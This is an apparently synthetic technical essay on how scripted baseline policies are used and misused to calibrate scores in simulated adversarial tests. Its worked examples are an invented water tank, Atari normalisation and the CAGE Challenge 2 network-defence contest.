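# Scripted baselines in simulated adversarial disruption tests

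## Disruption tests, scripted policies and the jobs a baseline does

A disruption test is a simulated run in which an attacker or an injected fault interferes with a system while testers score its performance and safety. Such tests exist for programs that defend computer networks (the most widely used are the CAGE Challenges, a series of public contests), power-grid controllers facing an opponent that disconnects lines, simulated robots, automated cars, and language models that encounter hostile text while operating software. Testers use simulation mostly out of necessity. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, note that nobody can train a network defender against live intrusions on a working network, so the evidence that such a defender might work comes almost entirely from simulators and small testbeds.

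If a defender scores minus 200 points on such a test, a reader cannot tell from the score alone whether that is excellent or useless. Testers therefore run other policies, called baselines, on the same test and compare the scores. Many baselines are scripted policies, which are decision rules that a person wrote by hand and that no training changes. Rice and colleagues describe their own hand-written defenders as "controls, not proposals", and the phrase fits most scripted baselines, since hardly anyone wants to deploy them.

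### The parts of a test

The simulator is a program that holds a state (such as which machines an intruder controls, or how fast a robot's leg is moving) and computes how that state changes from one time step to the next. At each step, the tested system receives an observation, chooses an action, and earns a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. A policy is whatever turns observations into actions. An episode is a run from start to finish, and its score is usually the sum of its rewards.

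The observation normally contains less information than the state. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) describes a network simulator in which defenders read an encoded digest of event logs, mixed with harmless background traffic. The simulator holds the list of compromised machines but never shows it to the defenders.

The disruptor is the part of the test that interferes with the agent. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disruptors by whether they act on the agent's observations, on its chosen actions before they are executed, or on the environment itself, for example by changing the length of a robot's leg or strengthening the wind. A disruptor can add random noise or aim for the worst case, and it can act at every step or only occasionally. In network defence, it is usually a full opponent with moves of its own.

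A safety condition is a requirement that the state must meet throughout the episode. It can reveal a brief disaster that a high total reward would hide. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated chemical plants, defines the probability of violation as the probability that the state goes outside its limits at least once during an episode. In practice, testers estimate this as the fraction of episodes with at least one breach.

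Most simulators also use chance, and they generate all their random draws from a number called the random seed. Two policies that start from the same seed face the same scenario, at least until their actions make the two runs diverge. Comparing them scenario by scenario is called a paired comparison. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) recommend it in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* because a seed that gives a difficult start then handicaps both policies alike. A policy that acts partly at random also needs a seed.

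Many of the tested systems come from reinforcement learning, which produces a policy by trial and error. The policy, usually a neural network with adjustable weights, begins by acting more or less at random. The training program runs episodes, calculates which actions led to more reward than expected, and adjusts the weights to make those actions more likely. The aim is to increase the expected return, the average over many episodes of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward at the first step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designer writes the reward, and training determines the behaviour. The agent also generates its own training data by acting, so two training runs that differ only in their seed can produce quite different policies. A learned agent, whether it comes from this process or is a language model, can therefore fail in ways that nobody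 wrote into it, which is a good reason to test it with deliberate disruptions before an adversary can exploit those failures.

### An invented water tank

This example and its numbers are invented. A tank 100 cm deep supplies a village, which draws 2 cm of water a minute. A pump adds 4 cm a minute while it runs, so the level rises by 2 cm a minute with the pump on and falls by 2 cm a minute with it off. An episode lasts 60 minutes and starts with the level at 50 cm. Each minute the controller reads a level sensor and switches the pump on or off. It earns one point for every minute that ends with the true level between 30 and 70 cm. The only safety condition is that the tank must not overflow. After minute 20 an intruder freezes the sensor's reading at 35 cm.

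*Investigation of Cyber Attacks on a Water Distribution System* (2019) describes a real counterpart to this attack. An attacker on a water testbed changed a tank's reading from 48% to 40%, so the controller requested more water and the tank overflowed.

The test compares four controllers. The do-nothing policy leaves the pump off. The threshold rule switches the pump on when the reading is 40 cm or less and off when it is 60 cm or more, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The true-level script applies the same thresholds to the actual level in the simulator, which no real controller could read. The learned controller is a small neural network that receives the last few readings and its own last few actions.

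| Controller | Reads | Points, no attack | Points, attack | What happens under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | nothing | 10 | 10 | runs dry at minute 25 |
| Threshold rule | sensor | 60 | 30 | reaches the brim at minute 45, then overflows |
| True-level script | true level | 60 | 60 | stays between 40 and 60 cm |
| Learned controller | sensor, own past actions | 58 | 54 | no overflow |

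### Floor, bar and ceiling

The learned controller's 54 points, compared with the do-nothing policy's score, show that it does something useful with the pump, but not that it copes with the attack. The threshold rule also beats the do-nothing policy by a wide margin, even though it floods the village.

Testers often call a do-nothing policy a lower bound. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) uses a network defender that only monitors as its lower bound. In the tank, doing nothing is a true lower bound, because the level needs ten minutes to leave the band in either direction and so no controller can score below 10. In other tests it may not be, since a network defender that keeps isolating healthy machines can do more damage than one that does nothing. The other common lower bound is a policy that picks actions at random. Patterson and colleagues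 recall a reviewer who complained that one of them had compared a card-playing program with humans and with the best search program but never with a random player. They came to agree with the reviewer.

The threshold rule sets a standard of competence, the score a sensible person would get by writing down the obvious policy. The learned controller beats it by 24 points under attack but loses to it by 2 without the attack, so the training brings no benefit on an ordinary day. The 24-point lead is also only over this particular rule. An engineer could write one that keeps a running estimate of the level, adding 4 cm for each minute of pumping and subtracting 2 cm for each minute of use. At minute 20 the estimate is 50 cm and the sensor reads 35 cm. The rule acts on the estimate and scores 60.

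The effort put into a scripted rule therefore matters as much as having one. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) compares a learned dam controller with policies it labels rule-based, which range from releasing a random amount of water, through always releasing the average or the maximum, to following a moving average of past demand. Patterson and colleagues, who point out that researchers usually spend far more time tuning their own method than its rivals, would rather give the baseline a small advantage than risk giving one to the new method.

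The true-level script shows what a controller can achieve with full knowledge. Its 60 points show that the pump is strong enough to hold the level, so the equipment does not explain the points the other controllers lose. The cleanest comparison in the table is between this script and the threshold rule, which differ only in what they read, so the 30 points between them are the loss from relying on the sensor. The 6 points between the learned controller and the true-level script are harder to interpret, because those two differ in both what they read and how they decide.

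Patterson and colleagues call such a baseline an oracle and the bar it sets "unobtainable but interesting". Bloor and colleagues use a strong version, a controller that plans ahead with a perfect model of the plant, including future disturbances. They measure a learned policy π by its optimality gap, Δ(π) = J(π\*) − J(π), where J is the expected return and π\* is the best possible policy. When the best policy is unknown, they use the planning controller in its place. This substitution may mislead, because a script with perfect information but clumsy rules can lose to an agent with worse information and better rules, in which case the script's score is not an upper bound. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (2026) avoids the problem by constructing test systems whose best policy is known in advance, but this method is limited to systems built for the purpose.

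Once a test has a floor and a ceiling, testers often rescale every score so that the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1. Any fault in the floor or the ceiling carries over into the resulting normalised score.

### The script on the other side

The intruder in the tank is a scripted policy too. It waits until minute 20 and writes a reading of 35 cm, whatever the controller does. A scripted attacker takes little effort to run, is repeatable, and treats every tested system alike, which makes comparisons fair. But the learned controller's 54 points only measure its performance against one value at one minute. If the intruder had frozen the reading at 65 cm, the threshold rule would have kept the pump off and run the tank dry. The table doesn't show what the learned controller would have done. An adaptive attacker would try many values and minutes against this particular controller and keep whichever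 combination did the most damage.

A weak scripted attacker makes every defender look good. In Jankowski's simulator, an intruder must scan a machine for services before it can break in, so a simple scripted attacker that skips the scan never compromises anything, and the benchmark looks "deceptively quiet". The attack success rate (the share of attacks after which the system does what the attacker wanted, or breaks a safety condition) would be zero however good or bad the defence was.

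A do-nothing attacker can test whether a defender recognises that there is no threat. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) explains that CAGE Challenge 2 includes one for this reason. The column without an attack serves the same purpose in the tank.

### Checking the test itself

So far the scripts have measured the controllers. They can also measure the test, and the tank fails twice.

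The do-nothing policy never overflows, so it is perfectly safe by the only safety condition in force, even though the village has no water from minute 25 on. The designer forgot half of the condition, and the simplest script in the set reveals the omission. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, routinely score an agent that does nothing before they let anyone optimise against a metric. The same fault occurs outside toy examples. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and that an agent that returns empty answers passes them.

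Zhu and colleagues ask that a task be solvable if and only if the agent has the skill under test. To check that an agent with the skill can solve the task, they suggest using an automatic solver to show that the set-up is correct. The true-level script does this for the tank. Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, has a hand-written expert policy for every task, according to Farama Foundation's *Expert Trajectories*. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) reports that some of these scripts often failed to finish within 150 steps, so the limit was extended to 200. Without that check, failures caused by the short limit would have been attributed to the learned agent.

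The tank test also fails the "only if" condition. A script that switches the pump on and off in alternate minutes, without reading any data, keeps the level around 50 cm and scores 60, with or without an attack. Even a coin toss each minute averages about 56, which is better than the learned controller's 54. The test was meant to measure how controllers handle false sensor readings, but it doesn't require them to use a sensor. *SMACv2* (2022) exposed a similar weakness in a popular test of cooperating game-playing agents by training policies that could see little more than the clock. These policies still won often in several scenarios because the original test had too little randomness. The remedy in both cases is more randomness. If the tank test draws the village's demand from a new random seed in each episode, the level under blind alternation drifts out of the band whenever demand is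 higher than usual.

### Two asymmetries

Two differences between scripts and learned agents can spoil a comparison even when the test itself is sound.

A script may have information that the agent lacks. The true-level script is given this information openly and deliberately, but a script can also benefit from what its writer knows. Somebody who knows that the intruder strikes after minute 20 can write a rule that ignores the sensor from minute 21 on. That rule uses only inputs that the learned controller could also read, but its score still depends on knowledge of the attacker's timetable. Where testers can run the same rule once on the true state and once on the agent's own observations, the difference between the two scores isolates the value of the extra information.

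A script may also be immune to an attack only because it never uses the attacked channel. The do-nothing policy loses no points to the intruder, so it ties for first place when controllers are ranked by points lost. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, built a more serious script of this kind for walking robots. It moves the joints in fixed rhythms and takes no sensor input, though it is only partly hand-written because an automatic search sets its dozen or so parameters. Sensor noise and sensor failure don't affect it, but pushes do. Comparing a learned agent with such a script can still be informative. If the script walks well without a given sensor, an agent that collapses when that sensor fails was depending on something it could have done without. The comparison doesn't show that the script withstands attacks in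 general.

To find that out, a tester has to attack something the script does use. Suppose the intruder leaves the sensor alone and jams the pump in the on position after minute 20. The true-level script has perfect information, but it scores 30 and overflows at minute 45. The do-nothing policy has almost emptied the tank by minute 20, so the jammed pump carries the level back up through the band. It scores 31 and never overflows.

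## How the choice of baseline sets the scale of a score

In the water tank, the learned controller scored 54 points under attack, the do-nothing policy 10 and the true-level script 60. Testers usually convert such numbers into a normalised score with the formula

N = (S − F) / (R − F)

where S is the agent's score, F is the floor and R is the reference, the score of the baseline that serves as the ceiling. The learned controller gets (54 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.88, and the threshold rule gets 0.40. An agent that does worse than the floor gets a negative score, and one that beats the reference gets more than 1.

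On a single scenario, this rescaling cannot change the order of two agents A and B, because the floor drops out when one normalised score is subtracted from the other:

N(A) − N(B) = (S(A) − S(B)) / (R − F)

Dividing by R − F preserves the sign of the difference only when the reference outscores the floor. If the intruder jams the tank's pump instead of freezing the sensor, the true-level script scores 30 and the do-nothing policy 31, so R − F is −1. A controller that happened to drain the tank to 30 cm just before the jam would score 40, the best possible result, but the formula would give it −9, while a controller that scored only 25 would get +6. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) divides by the absolute value of R − F, which would restore the order here, but a scale only one point wide would still be useless.

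### Averaging turns baselines into weights

The ranking of two agents can change once testers average over several scenarios. Suppose two scenarios both have a floor of 0, and the scripted reference scores 100 in the first and 10 in the second.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, raw score | 80 | 2 | 41 |
| Agent B, raw score | 60 | 6 | 33 |
| Agent A, normalised | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
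| Agent B, normalised | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Agent A, stronger script in scenario 2 (R = 40) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.425 |
| Agent B, stronger script in scenario 2 (R = 40) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

A has the higher raw mean, but B has the higher normalised mean. Replacing the scenario 2 script, which scores 10, with one that scores 40 puts A ahead on the normalised mean too, although neither agent has changed. The agents tie when the script's score, R, is 20, because B's four-point lead in scenario 2 then equals A's twenty-point lead in scenario 1 after normalisation.

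Normalising weights each scenario's raw difference between the agents by 1 / (R − F) in the average, so a point counts most in scenarios where the reference barely beats the floor. That gap may be small because nobody can influence the scenario much, or because nobody wrote a good script for it. The raw mean isn't neutral either, since it weights scenarios by however many points their designers happened to award. A tester who normalises should be able to explain why a point in scenario 2 deserves ten times the weight of a point in scenario 1. The question also matters when organisers build the scale into an official score, as in the power-grid competition.

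A geometric mean (the n-th root of the product of n scores) avoids part of the problem. With floors of 0, the references become a common factor that cancels when two agents are compared, so B's geometric mean is 1.5 times A's with either script. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026), a paper on measuring processor speed, recommends caution with arithmetic and harmonic means because the choice of baseline can change the rankings they produce. But disruption tests can seldom use the geometric mean, because a single score equal to the floor makes the whole product zero, and scores below the floor make it meaningless. Unlike the references, the floor doesn't cancel, so the choice of weak baseline still matters.

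In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues asked 16 coding agents to speed up scientific programs and scored each agent by the fraction of the original running time it saved. They then rescored the agents against a baseline made faster only by changes to its configuration. Every score fell, by between 0.5 and 2.4 percentage points. The top agents kept their order, but GLM-5.3, which fell from 39.7% to 38.3%, overtook DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which fell from 40.1% to 37.7%. The order of these two is uncertain under either baseline, because re-timing the same programs moves a score by about 1.5 points.

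The scoring rule can also change how submissions rank. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined eight submissions that appear on two benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency. The two official rankings disagree on the order of 9 of the 28 pairs. GSO counts how often an agent reaches the level of a reference solution, and applying this rule to the SWE-fficiency results cut the disagreements to 6. Applying SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean to the GSO results raised them to 11.

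References also change over time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the formula above to combine benchmarks during the development of an AI model, and the developers replaced the upper reference with stronger models along the way. An unchanged model's score would fall as the upper reference improved, so the report restricts comparisons to scores computed with the same references.

### Random players, professional testers and world records

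Much of the experience with normalised scores comes from video games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) used Atari 2600 games to test learning programs. Each game awards points differently, so the scores needed a common scale. Dividing each score by a random player's average worked badly in Freeway. A random player scores almost nothing in that game, so the learning programs' scores of 10 to 20 became thousands after the division.

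A second attempt scaled scores by the range between the worst and best of 37 simple policies. One of these acted at random, and the rest were built around single actions. This helped in most games but not in Zaxxon, where the best simple policy scored 2 points and the best learned agent 3,365. That game alone made one learning method look far superior on average. A third attempt scaled scores by the worst and best learned agents. This keeps every score between 0 and 1, but in the game Venture it gave a perfect 1 to an agent that played far worse than a person. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) also takes its limits from the data, using the lowest and highest scores found when the results are resampled. The tester then doesn't have to choose a baseline, but the scale has no fixed standard of competence.

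In the Atari games Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, a policy that never acts beat every learned agent because it lost no points. If a random player's score sets the floor of the scale, an agent in these games could earn a positive normalised score while doing worse than the idle policy.

In 2015, Mnih and colleagues published Atari scores for a random player and a professional games tester, which researchers adopted as 0 and 1 on a normalized scale. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses the same scores as fixed constants. The two baselines are 12 points apart in Boxing (0.1 and 12.1) and almost 70,000 apart in Private Eye (24.9 and 69,571.3), so one point in Boxing counts as much as about 5,800 in Private Eye. A Boxing score of 100, which search programs had reached by 2012, becomes 8.3 on the normalized scale and adds 0.32 to an average over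 26 games.

Whether an agent counts as superhuman also depends on the reference. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) replaced the professional tester's scores with human world records. The median score of Rainbow, then a leading learned agent, fell from about 200% of the human reference to 4.2%. Record holders had often played for hours, while researchers typically stopped agents after 30 minutes, so Toromanoff and colleagues also removed the time limit. This raised Rainbow's median only from 2.61% to 2.83% in their stricter test, so the time limit explains little of the gap.

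Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed that the order of Atari agents also depends on how researchers summarise the normalised scores. A few games can dominate the mean: two agents scored above 50 on James Bond alone. The median goes too far the other way, since an agent can score zero on nearly half the games without affecting it. They recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of all runs and averages the rest. They also suggest an "optimality gap", here meaning the average shortfall below a normalised score of 1, with no credit for any surplus. (Bloor and colleagues use the same term for the distance from the best possible policy.)

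For safety tests, the interquartile mean has an obvious drawback, because the discarded bottom quarter may contain the disasters. The shortfall measure keeps them.

Agarwal and colleagues also criticised the use of a learned baseline. Researchers had reported scores on Procgen, a set of 16 games with varied levels, relative to PPO, a widely used training algorithm. As a result, a small fraction of the games determined most of the average. Agarwal and colleagues suggested scaling each game's scores by its estimated minimum and maximum instead.

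### Score under disruption and drop from the undisturbed score

Testers of robustness often use a more personal reference, namely the agent's own score without the attack. The following numbers are invented.

| Policy | Undisturbed | Under disruption | Drop | Share of lead over do-nothing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 | 60 | 40 | 56% |
| Agent B | 70 | 50 | 20 | 67% |
| Do-nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | undefined |

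As in the water tank, the do-nothing policy loses nothing, so it ranks first by smallest drop. B comes second and A last, the reverse of the order by score under disruption. An agent's drop can be small because it copes with the attack or because, like the do-nothing policy, it scores low even without the attack.

The drop is a bad basis for choosing between these policies. If a fraction p of episodes contains an attack, A averages 100 − 40p points and B averages 70 − 20p, so A is ahead for every p from 0 to 1. The drop becomes useful when the attack in the test is a milder version of the one testers fear. If damage grew in proportion to the attack's strength, A and B would tie at 40 points under an attack 1.5 times as strong, and B would lead beyond that. Running the stronger attack would be better than relying on this extrapolation.

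The last column of the table shows the fraction of an agent's original lead over the do-nothing policy that remains. The do-nothing policy no longer ranks first because 0 divided by 0 is undefined, but B still ranks above A. This fraction is useful for diagnosing a weakness. The choice of denominator similarly affects measures of recovered damage in CAGE Challenge 4.

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained a simulated running robot with six methods meant to resist false sensor readings, then tested each against 2,328 trained attackers and recorded the worst result. WocaR-RL had the best undisturbed score, 5,666, but fell to −89 under attack. Radial had the smallest drop, from 4,054 to 4,028. Their own method, Advis, fell from 4,781 to 4,111, which was the best score under attack. Its 83-point lead over Radial is small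 beside standard deviations of more than 500, so WocaR-RL's large drop is a more reliable finding than Advis's lead.

They also warn against averaging over attackers. In one of their comparisons, both the mean and the median ranked an agent with catastrophic failures first. The minimum and the average over the worst few per cent of attackers don't have this problem.

Dividing by the undisturbed score, instead of subtracting from it, also produces odd results. In *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a poorly trained agent in a moon-landing game scored 1.28 to 1.47 under three attacks, where 1 means no change. Mohan and colleagues do not regard this as robustness, because the agent was close to a random player and small disturbances sometimes helped it. Another agent, in a driving simulator, scored exactly 1.000 under all three attacks, with and without each of six defences, some of which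 badly harmed other agents' performance. A policy that ignores its observations would get the same scores, so this test, like the water tank, may not require an agent to use its sensors.

### Uncertainty in the baselines

The floor and the reference are themselves estimates from a limited number of episodes. If the measured S, F and R contain small errors e(S), e(F) and e(R), the error in the normalised score is roughly

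[e(S) − (1 − N) · e(F) − N · e(R)] / (R − F)

An error in the floor matters most for agents that score near it, and an error in the reference matters most for agents that match or exceed it. If the professional's true average in Boxing were 13.1 instead of 12.1, a raw score of 100 would normalize to 7.7 instead of 8.3. More runs of the agent would reduce only the error in its own score. Every agent on the benchmark shares the errors in the floor and the reference, so these cannot reverse the ranking of agents on one scenario, but they change how much each scenario counts in an average.

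When the two baseline scores are close together, the same error in points is a larger percentage of the scale. In the Atari game Time Pilot, the random player scores 3,568 and the human 5,925. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) lists the 2015 agent DQN at 5,947, or 100.9% on a scale where the random player is 0% and the human is 100%. The standard deviation over 30 episodes was 1,600 points, which implies a standard error of about 290 points, or 12 percentage points on that scale. Even if the human score were known exactly, this error would be too large to tell whether DQN had reached it.

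Testers should therefore run scripted baselines on several seeds and include the resulting uncertainty in the normalised score. They can estimate it with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the recorded results with replacement and recalculates the score each time. The spread of the recalculated scores gives an interval. Agarwal and colleagues resample separately within each task, so every resample includes every task. Testers must also resample the baseline's episodes, because treating F and R as constants leaves out baseline error and makes the interval too narrow.

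Estimating a hand-written script's score more reliably takes only more episodes, but a learned agent also needs more training runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, where researchers had typically reported 3 to 10 runs. They found that reliable comparisons of medians needed 50 to 100 runs, and that one algorithm, DER, may be better than another, OTR, although the published scores implied the opposite. Fixing the random seeds makes a result repeatable, but it doesn't show whether other seeds would give the same result.

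The average over training runs isn't always the right quantity to compare with a script. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that 30% of PPO's runs failed completely on a pendulum swing-up task. More runs shrink the error bar around the mean, but they don't make failures rarer. Somebody who trains once and deploys the result could get one of those failures. A script is the same program every time, and a comparison of means leaves out that advantage.

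Paired comparisons reduce some of this noise. If two policies have equally variable scores, running them on the same seeds multiplies the variance of the measured difference by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their scores across seeds. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this in a simulated economy by adding a basic income to a learned tax policy. With 44 runs in total, the estimated effect on a measure of wealth inequality was −0.039. The paired interval was −0.052 to −0.027, while the unpaired interval was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. The correlations in this simulator mostly exceeded 0.9. Pairing doesn't help when scores are uncorrelated, and it makes the estimate noisier when they are negatively correlated.

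Pairing runs on the same seed helps much less in network defence. Rice and colleagues found that the standard evaluation in CAGE Challenge 4 sets the seed of the simulated network but not that of the defender, which chooses its actions partly at random. For a published defender called KEEP, these random choices and their consequences account for 88.9% of the variation between episodes. Two copies of the same policy differed by up to 14.9 points on identical network seeds. If the remaining 11% comes from the scenario, pairing two copies that make independent random choices removes only about a ninth of the variance. Averaging over repeated runs of each defender is then more useful. When Rice and colleagues estimated the scores of two leading defenders this way, each interval was about 20 points wide, while the gap between first and second place on the leaderboard was 4.65 points.

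*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found a similar pattern in language models, whose answers to the same question vary between attempts. On a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 percentage points before an unpaired comparison is statistically significant. Either pairing the questions or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

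Wang also shows why comparing every agent with one fixed baseline cannot give error bars for every pair of agents. Two learned agents may succeed and fail on almost the same scenarios, and a script on quite different ones. Each agent's lead over the script is then uncertain, although the difference between the agents may be known quite precisely. Testers who want to rank the two agents should compare them directly, scenario by scenario, instead of comparing their leads over the script.

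## CAGE Challenge 2: network defenders against two attack scripts

In the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenges, teams submit programs that defend a simulated computer network. TTCP, a defence-research partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, runs the contests. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge*, the first ran from August 2021 to February 2022 and the second from April to July 2022. Both use a simulator called CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym), in which one program attacks the network while another defends it. In Challenge 2, the attackers are short scripts that contestants could study and train against. Researchers have since measured how slight changes to those scripts affect the leading defenders.

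### The network, the defender and the attackers

The Challenge 2 network has 13 machines in three groups, separated by firewalls. The first group has five office computers. The second has three company servers and the defender's own machine. The third has three more hosts and the operational server, which keeps a factory running. The attacker begins each episode in full control of one office computer, and the defender can never remove it from there. To reach the operational server, the attacker has to pass through the company servers. On the way it must find each machine, scan it for services, exploit a weakness in one of them and raise its access from ordinary user to root, which means full control. Once it has root on the operational server, it can disrupt the factory at every step.

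The defender chooses one of 145 actions at each step. Sleep and Monitor need no target, and the other 143 each apply one of 11 commands to one of 13 machines: Analyse looks for traces of an intruder, Remove ejects an intruder that doesn't yet have root, Restore resets the machine to a clean state whatever access the intruder has, and eight decoy commands set up different fake services to waste the attacker's time. The defender observes four bits per machine, which record signs of scanning or exploitation and the access the intruder seems to have. Simulated office staff cause false alarms, and some real break-ins raise no alarm.

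Kiely and colleagues give the reward at each step as

R = −0.1h − s − r − 10d

where h is the number of ordinary hosts on which the attacker has root (not counting its starting point), s is the number of servers on which it has root, r is 1 if the defender used Restore, and d is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. A perfect defence scores 0. Restoring a machine costs as much as leaving the attacker in control of an office computer for ten steps, so a defender that restores at every alarm pays heavily for its caution.

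The challenge has three scripted attackers. B-line starts with the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without a map and tries to take over every machine in one group before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing. Defenders are not told which attacker they face. The organisers ran every submitted defender against each attacker in games of 30, 50 and 100 steps, with 1,000 episodes per combination, and added up the nine average scores.

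### The organisers' baselines

*Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the scores of four baselines that the organisers supplied: a defender trained with PPO, a rule that uses only Restore, a random player and a do-nothing policy.

| Baseline | Total | B-line, 30 steps | B-line, 50 | B-line, 100 | Meander, 30 steps | Meander, 50 | Meander, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
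| PPO | −95.47 | −8.75 | −14.92 | −30.19 | −7.31 | −12.04 | −22.21 |
| Restore-only rule | −823.89 | −58.33 | −93.05 | −184.34 | −44.29 | −85.75 | −192.63 |
| Random | −2,015.61 | −154.06 | −347.10 | −726.92 | −33.43 | −171.49 | −566.41 |
| Do-nothing | −3,112.20 | −218.65 | −480.17 | −1,134.03 | −39.31 | −267.60 | −972.43 |

The do-nothing policy loses about 13 points for every extra step against B-line, and 10 of those are the penalty for a disrupted factory. Most of the gap between its score of −3,112 and a perfect 0 therefore depends on whether the defender keeps the attacker off the operational server, which makes the policy a poor baseline for comparing good defenders. The contest's winner, from team CardiffUni, scored −54.57. On a scale where the do-nothing policy marks 0 and a perfect defence marks 1, the PPO baseline gets 0.969 and the winner 0.982. If the restore-only rule marks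 0 instead, they get 0.884 and 0.934.

But the restore-only rule is a weak standard of competence. In 30-step games against Meander it does worse than the random player and worse than doing nothing. The totals also include games against the Sleep attacker, which the table leaves out, and subtraction shows that the rule lost 165.5 points in them. Those games last 180 steps altogether and the only possible penalty is 1 point per Restore, so the rule restored a machine on about 92% of steps while nobody was attacking. (The random player gives a check on this subtraction. Restore makes up 13 of the 145 actions, which predicts a loss of 16.1 points over 180 steps, and its missing points come to 16.2.)

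A person could easily write a better rule, one that places decoys in quiet moments, analyses a suspicious machine and tries Remove, which carries no penalty, before Restore, which does. The contest included no such rule to compare with the learned agents. Of the eighteen submissions Kiely and colleagues received, only one used no neural networks. It was a tree-search program that scored lowest and ran too slowly to finish the evaluation. The learned defenders' large lead over the restore-only rule is weak evidence of how they would compare with careful hand-written rules.

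As a high-end reference, Wolk and colleagues trained a defender with privileged information. It received no false alarms, missed no break-ins and knew which attacker it faced. It scored −54.73, slightly worse than the winner, which had none of these advantages. Its score isn't a ceiling, because it is a learned agent with mostly default training settings. The same limit applies to perfect-information scripts that act clumsily. Wolk and colleagues' own best entry, which took second place, had 37 networks vote on each action. Against B-line in 100-step games, it lost 11.5 points, while the privileged defender lost 14.94. They suggest that B-line's fixed route makes its next move easy to guess, so accurate alarms add little.

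### Fitting the defender to the scripts

The most successful design in the contest exploited the small number of attackers. It trains one specialist defender against B-line and another against Meander, then adds a selector that identifies the attacker and hands control to the matching specialist. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Hicks and colleagues, 2022) describes this design, which the team that won Challenge 1 had already used. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) refines it for Challenge 2. Both papers also report how each specialist performs against the attacker it was not trained against.

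| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge 1, B-line specialist | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Challenge 1, Meander specialist | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Challenge 1, both specialists with a learned selector | −11.01 | −5.84 |
| Challenge 2, B-line specialist | −12.95 | −269.64 |
| Challenge 2, Meander specialist | −24.91 | −17.71 |
| Challenge 2, restore-only rule | −184.34 | −192.63 |

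The Challenge 2 scores are for 100-step games. Against B-line, the B-line specialist loses a fourteenth as many points as the restore-only rule, but against Meander it does worse than that rule. A second B-line specialist, trained on a slightly different form of the observations, scored −14.43 against B-line and −145.26 against Meander. Both specialists fail against Meander, but the size of the drop varies a good deal. The Meander specialist does much better against the attacker it didn't train on. Meander moves through the whole network, which gives its opponent more varied practice, whereas B-line repeats nearly the same path.

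The selector can be very simple. Foley, Wang and colleagues recorded the attackers' moves inside the simulator, drew them as diagrams and noticed that the two scripts behave differently almost from the start. They then wrote a one-line rule that labels the attacker Meander if it scans two different machines within the first four steps. The rule identified the attacker correctly in all 1,000 test episodes. A selector trained with PPO identified B-line correctly 76.8% of the time at the fourth step and never identified Meander.

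The four-step rule uses only what the defender can observe, but it works because its designers had watched these particular attackers with access to information the defender lacks. The water-tank rule similarly benefited from its writer's knowledge of when the intruder would strike. The four-step rule distinguishes between two known scripts, so it would classify a third kind of attacker as one of them.

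*Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) describes a defender that repeatedly estimates the hidden state of the network. At each step, the program takes a set of possible states, simulates each one forward in a copy of the simulator and keeps those that would have produced the alarms it received. A trained neural network then chooses an action based on one of the remaining states. In 100-step games, this defender scored −12.82 against B-line and −11.56 against Meander, compared with −13.76 and −16.60 for the contest winner.

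The copy of the simulator includes the attacker's script, so the defender locates the intruder by running the intruder's own program. Le and Stadler also trained a separate defender for each attacker, while the winner's published scores come from games in which it had to work out which attacker it faced. Their result is good evidence that better tracking of the hidden state helps against a known opponent, but this difference makes it weaker evidence of a better all-round defender.

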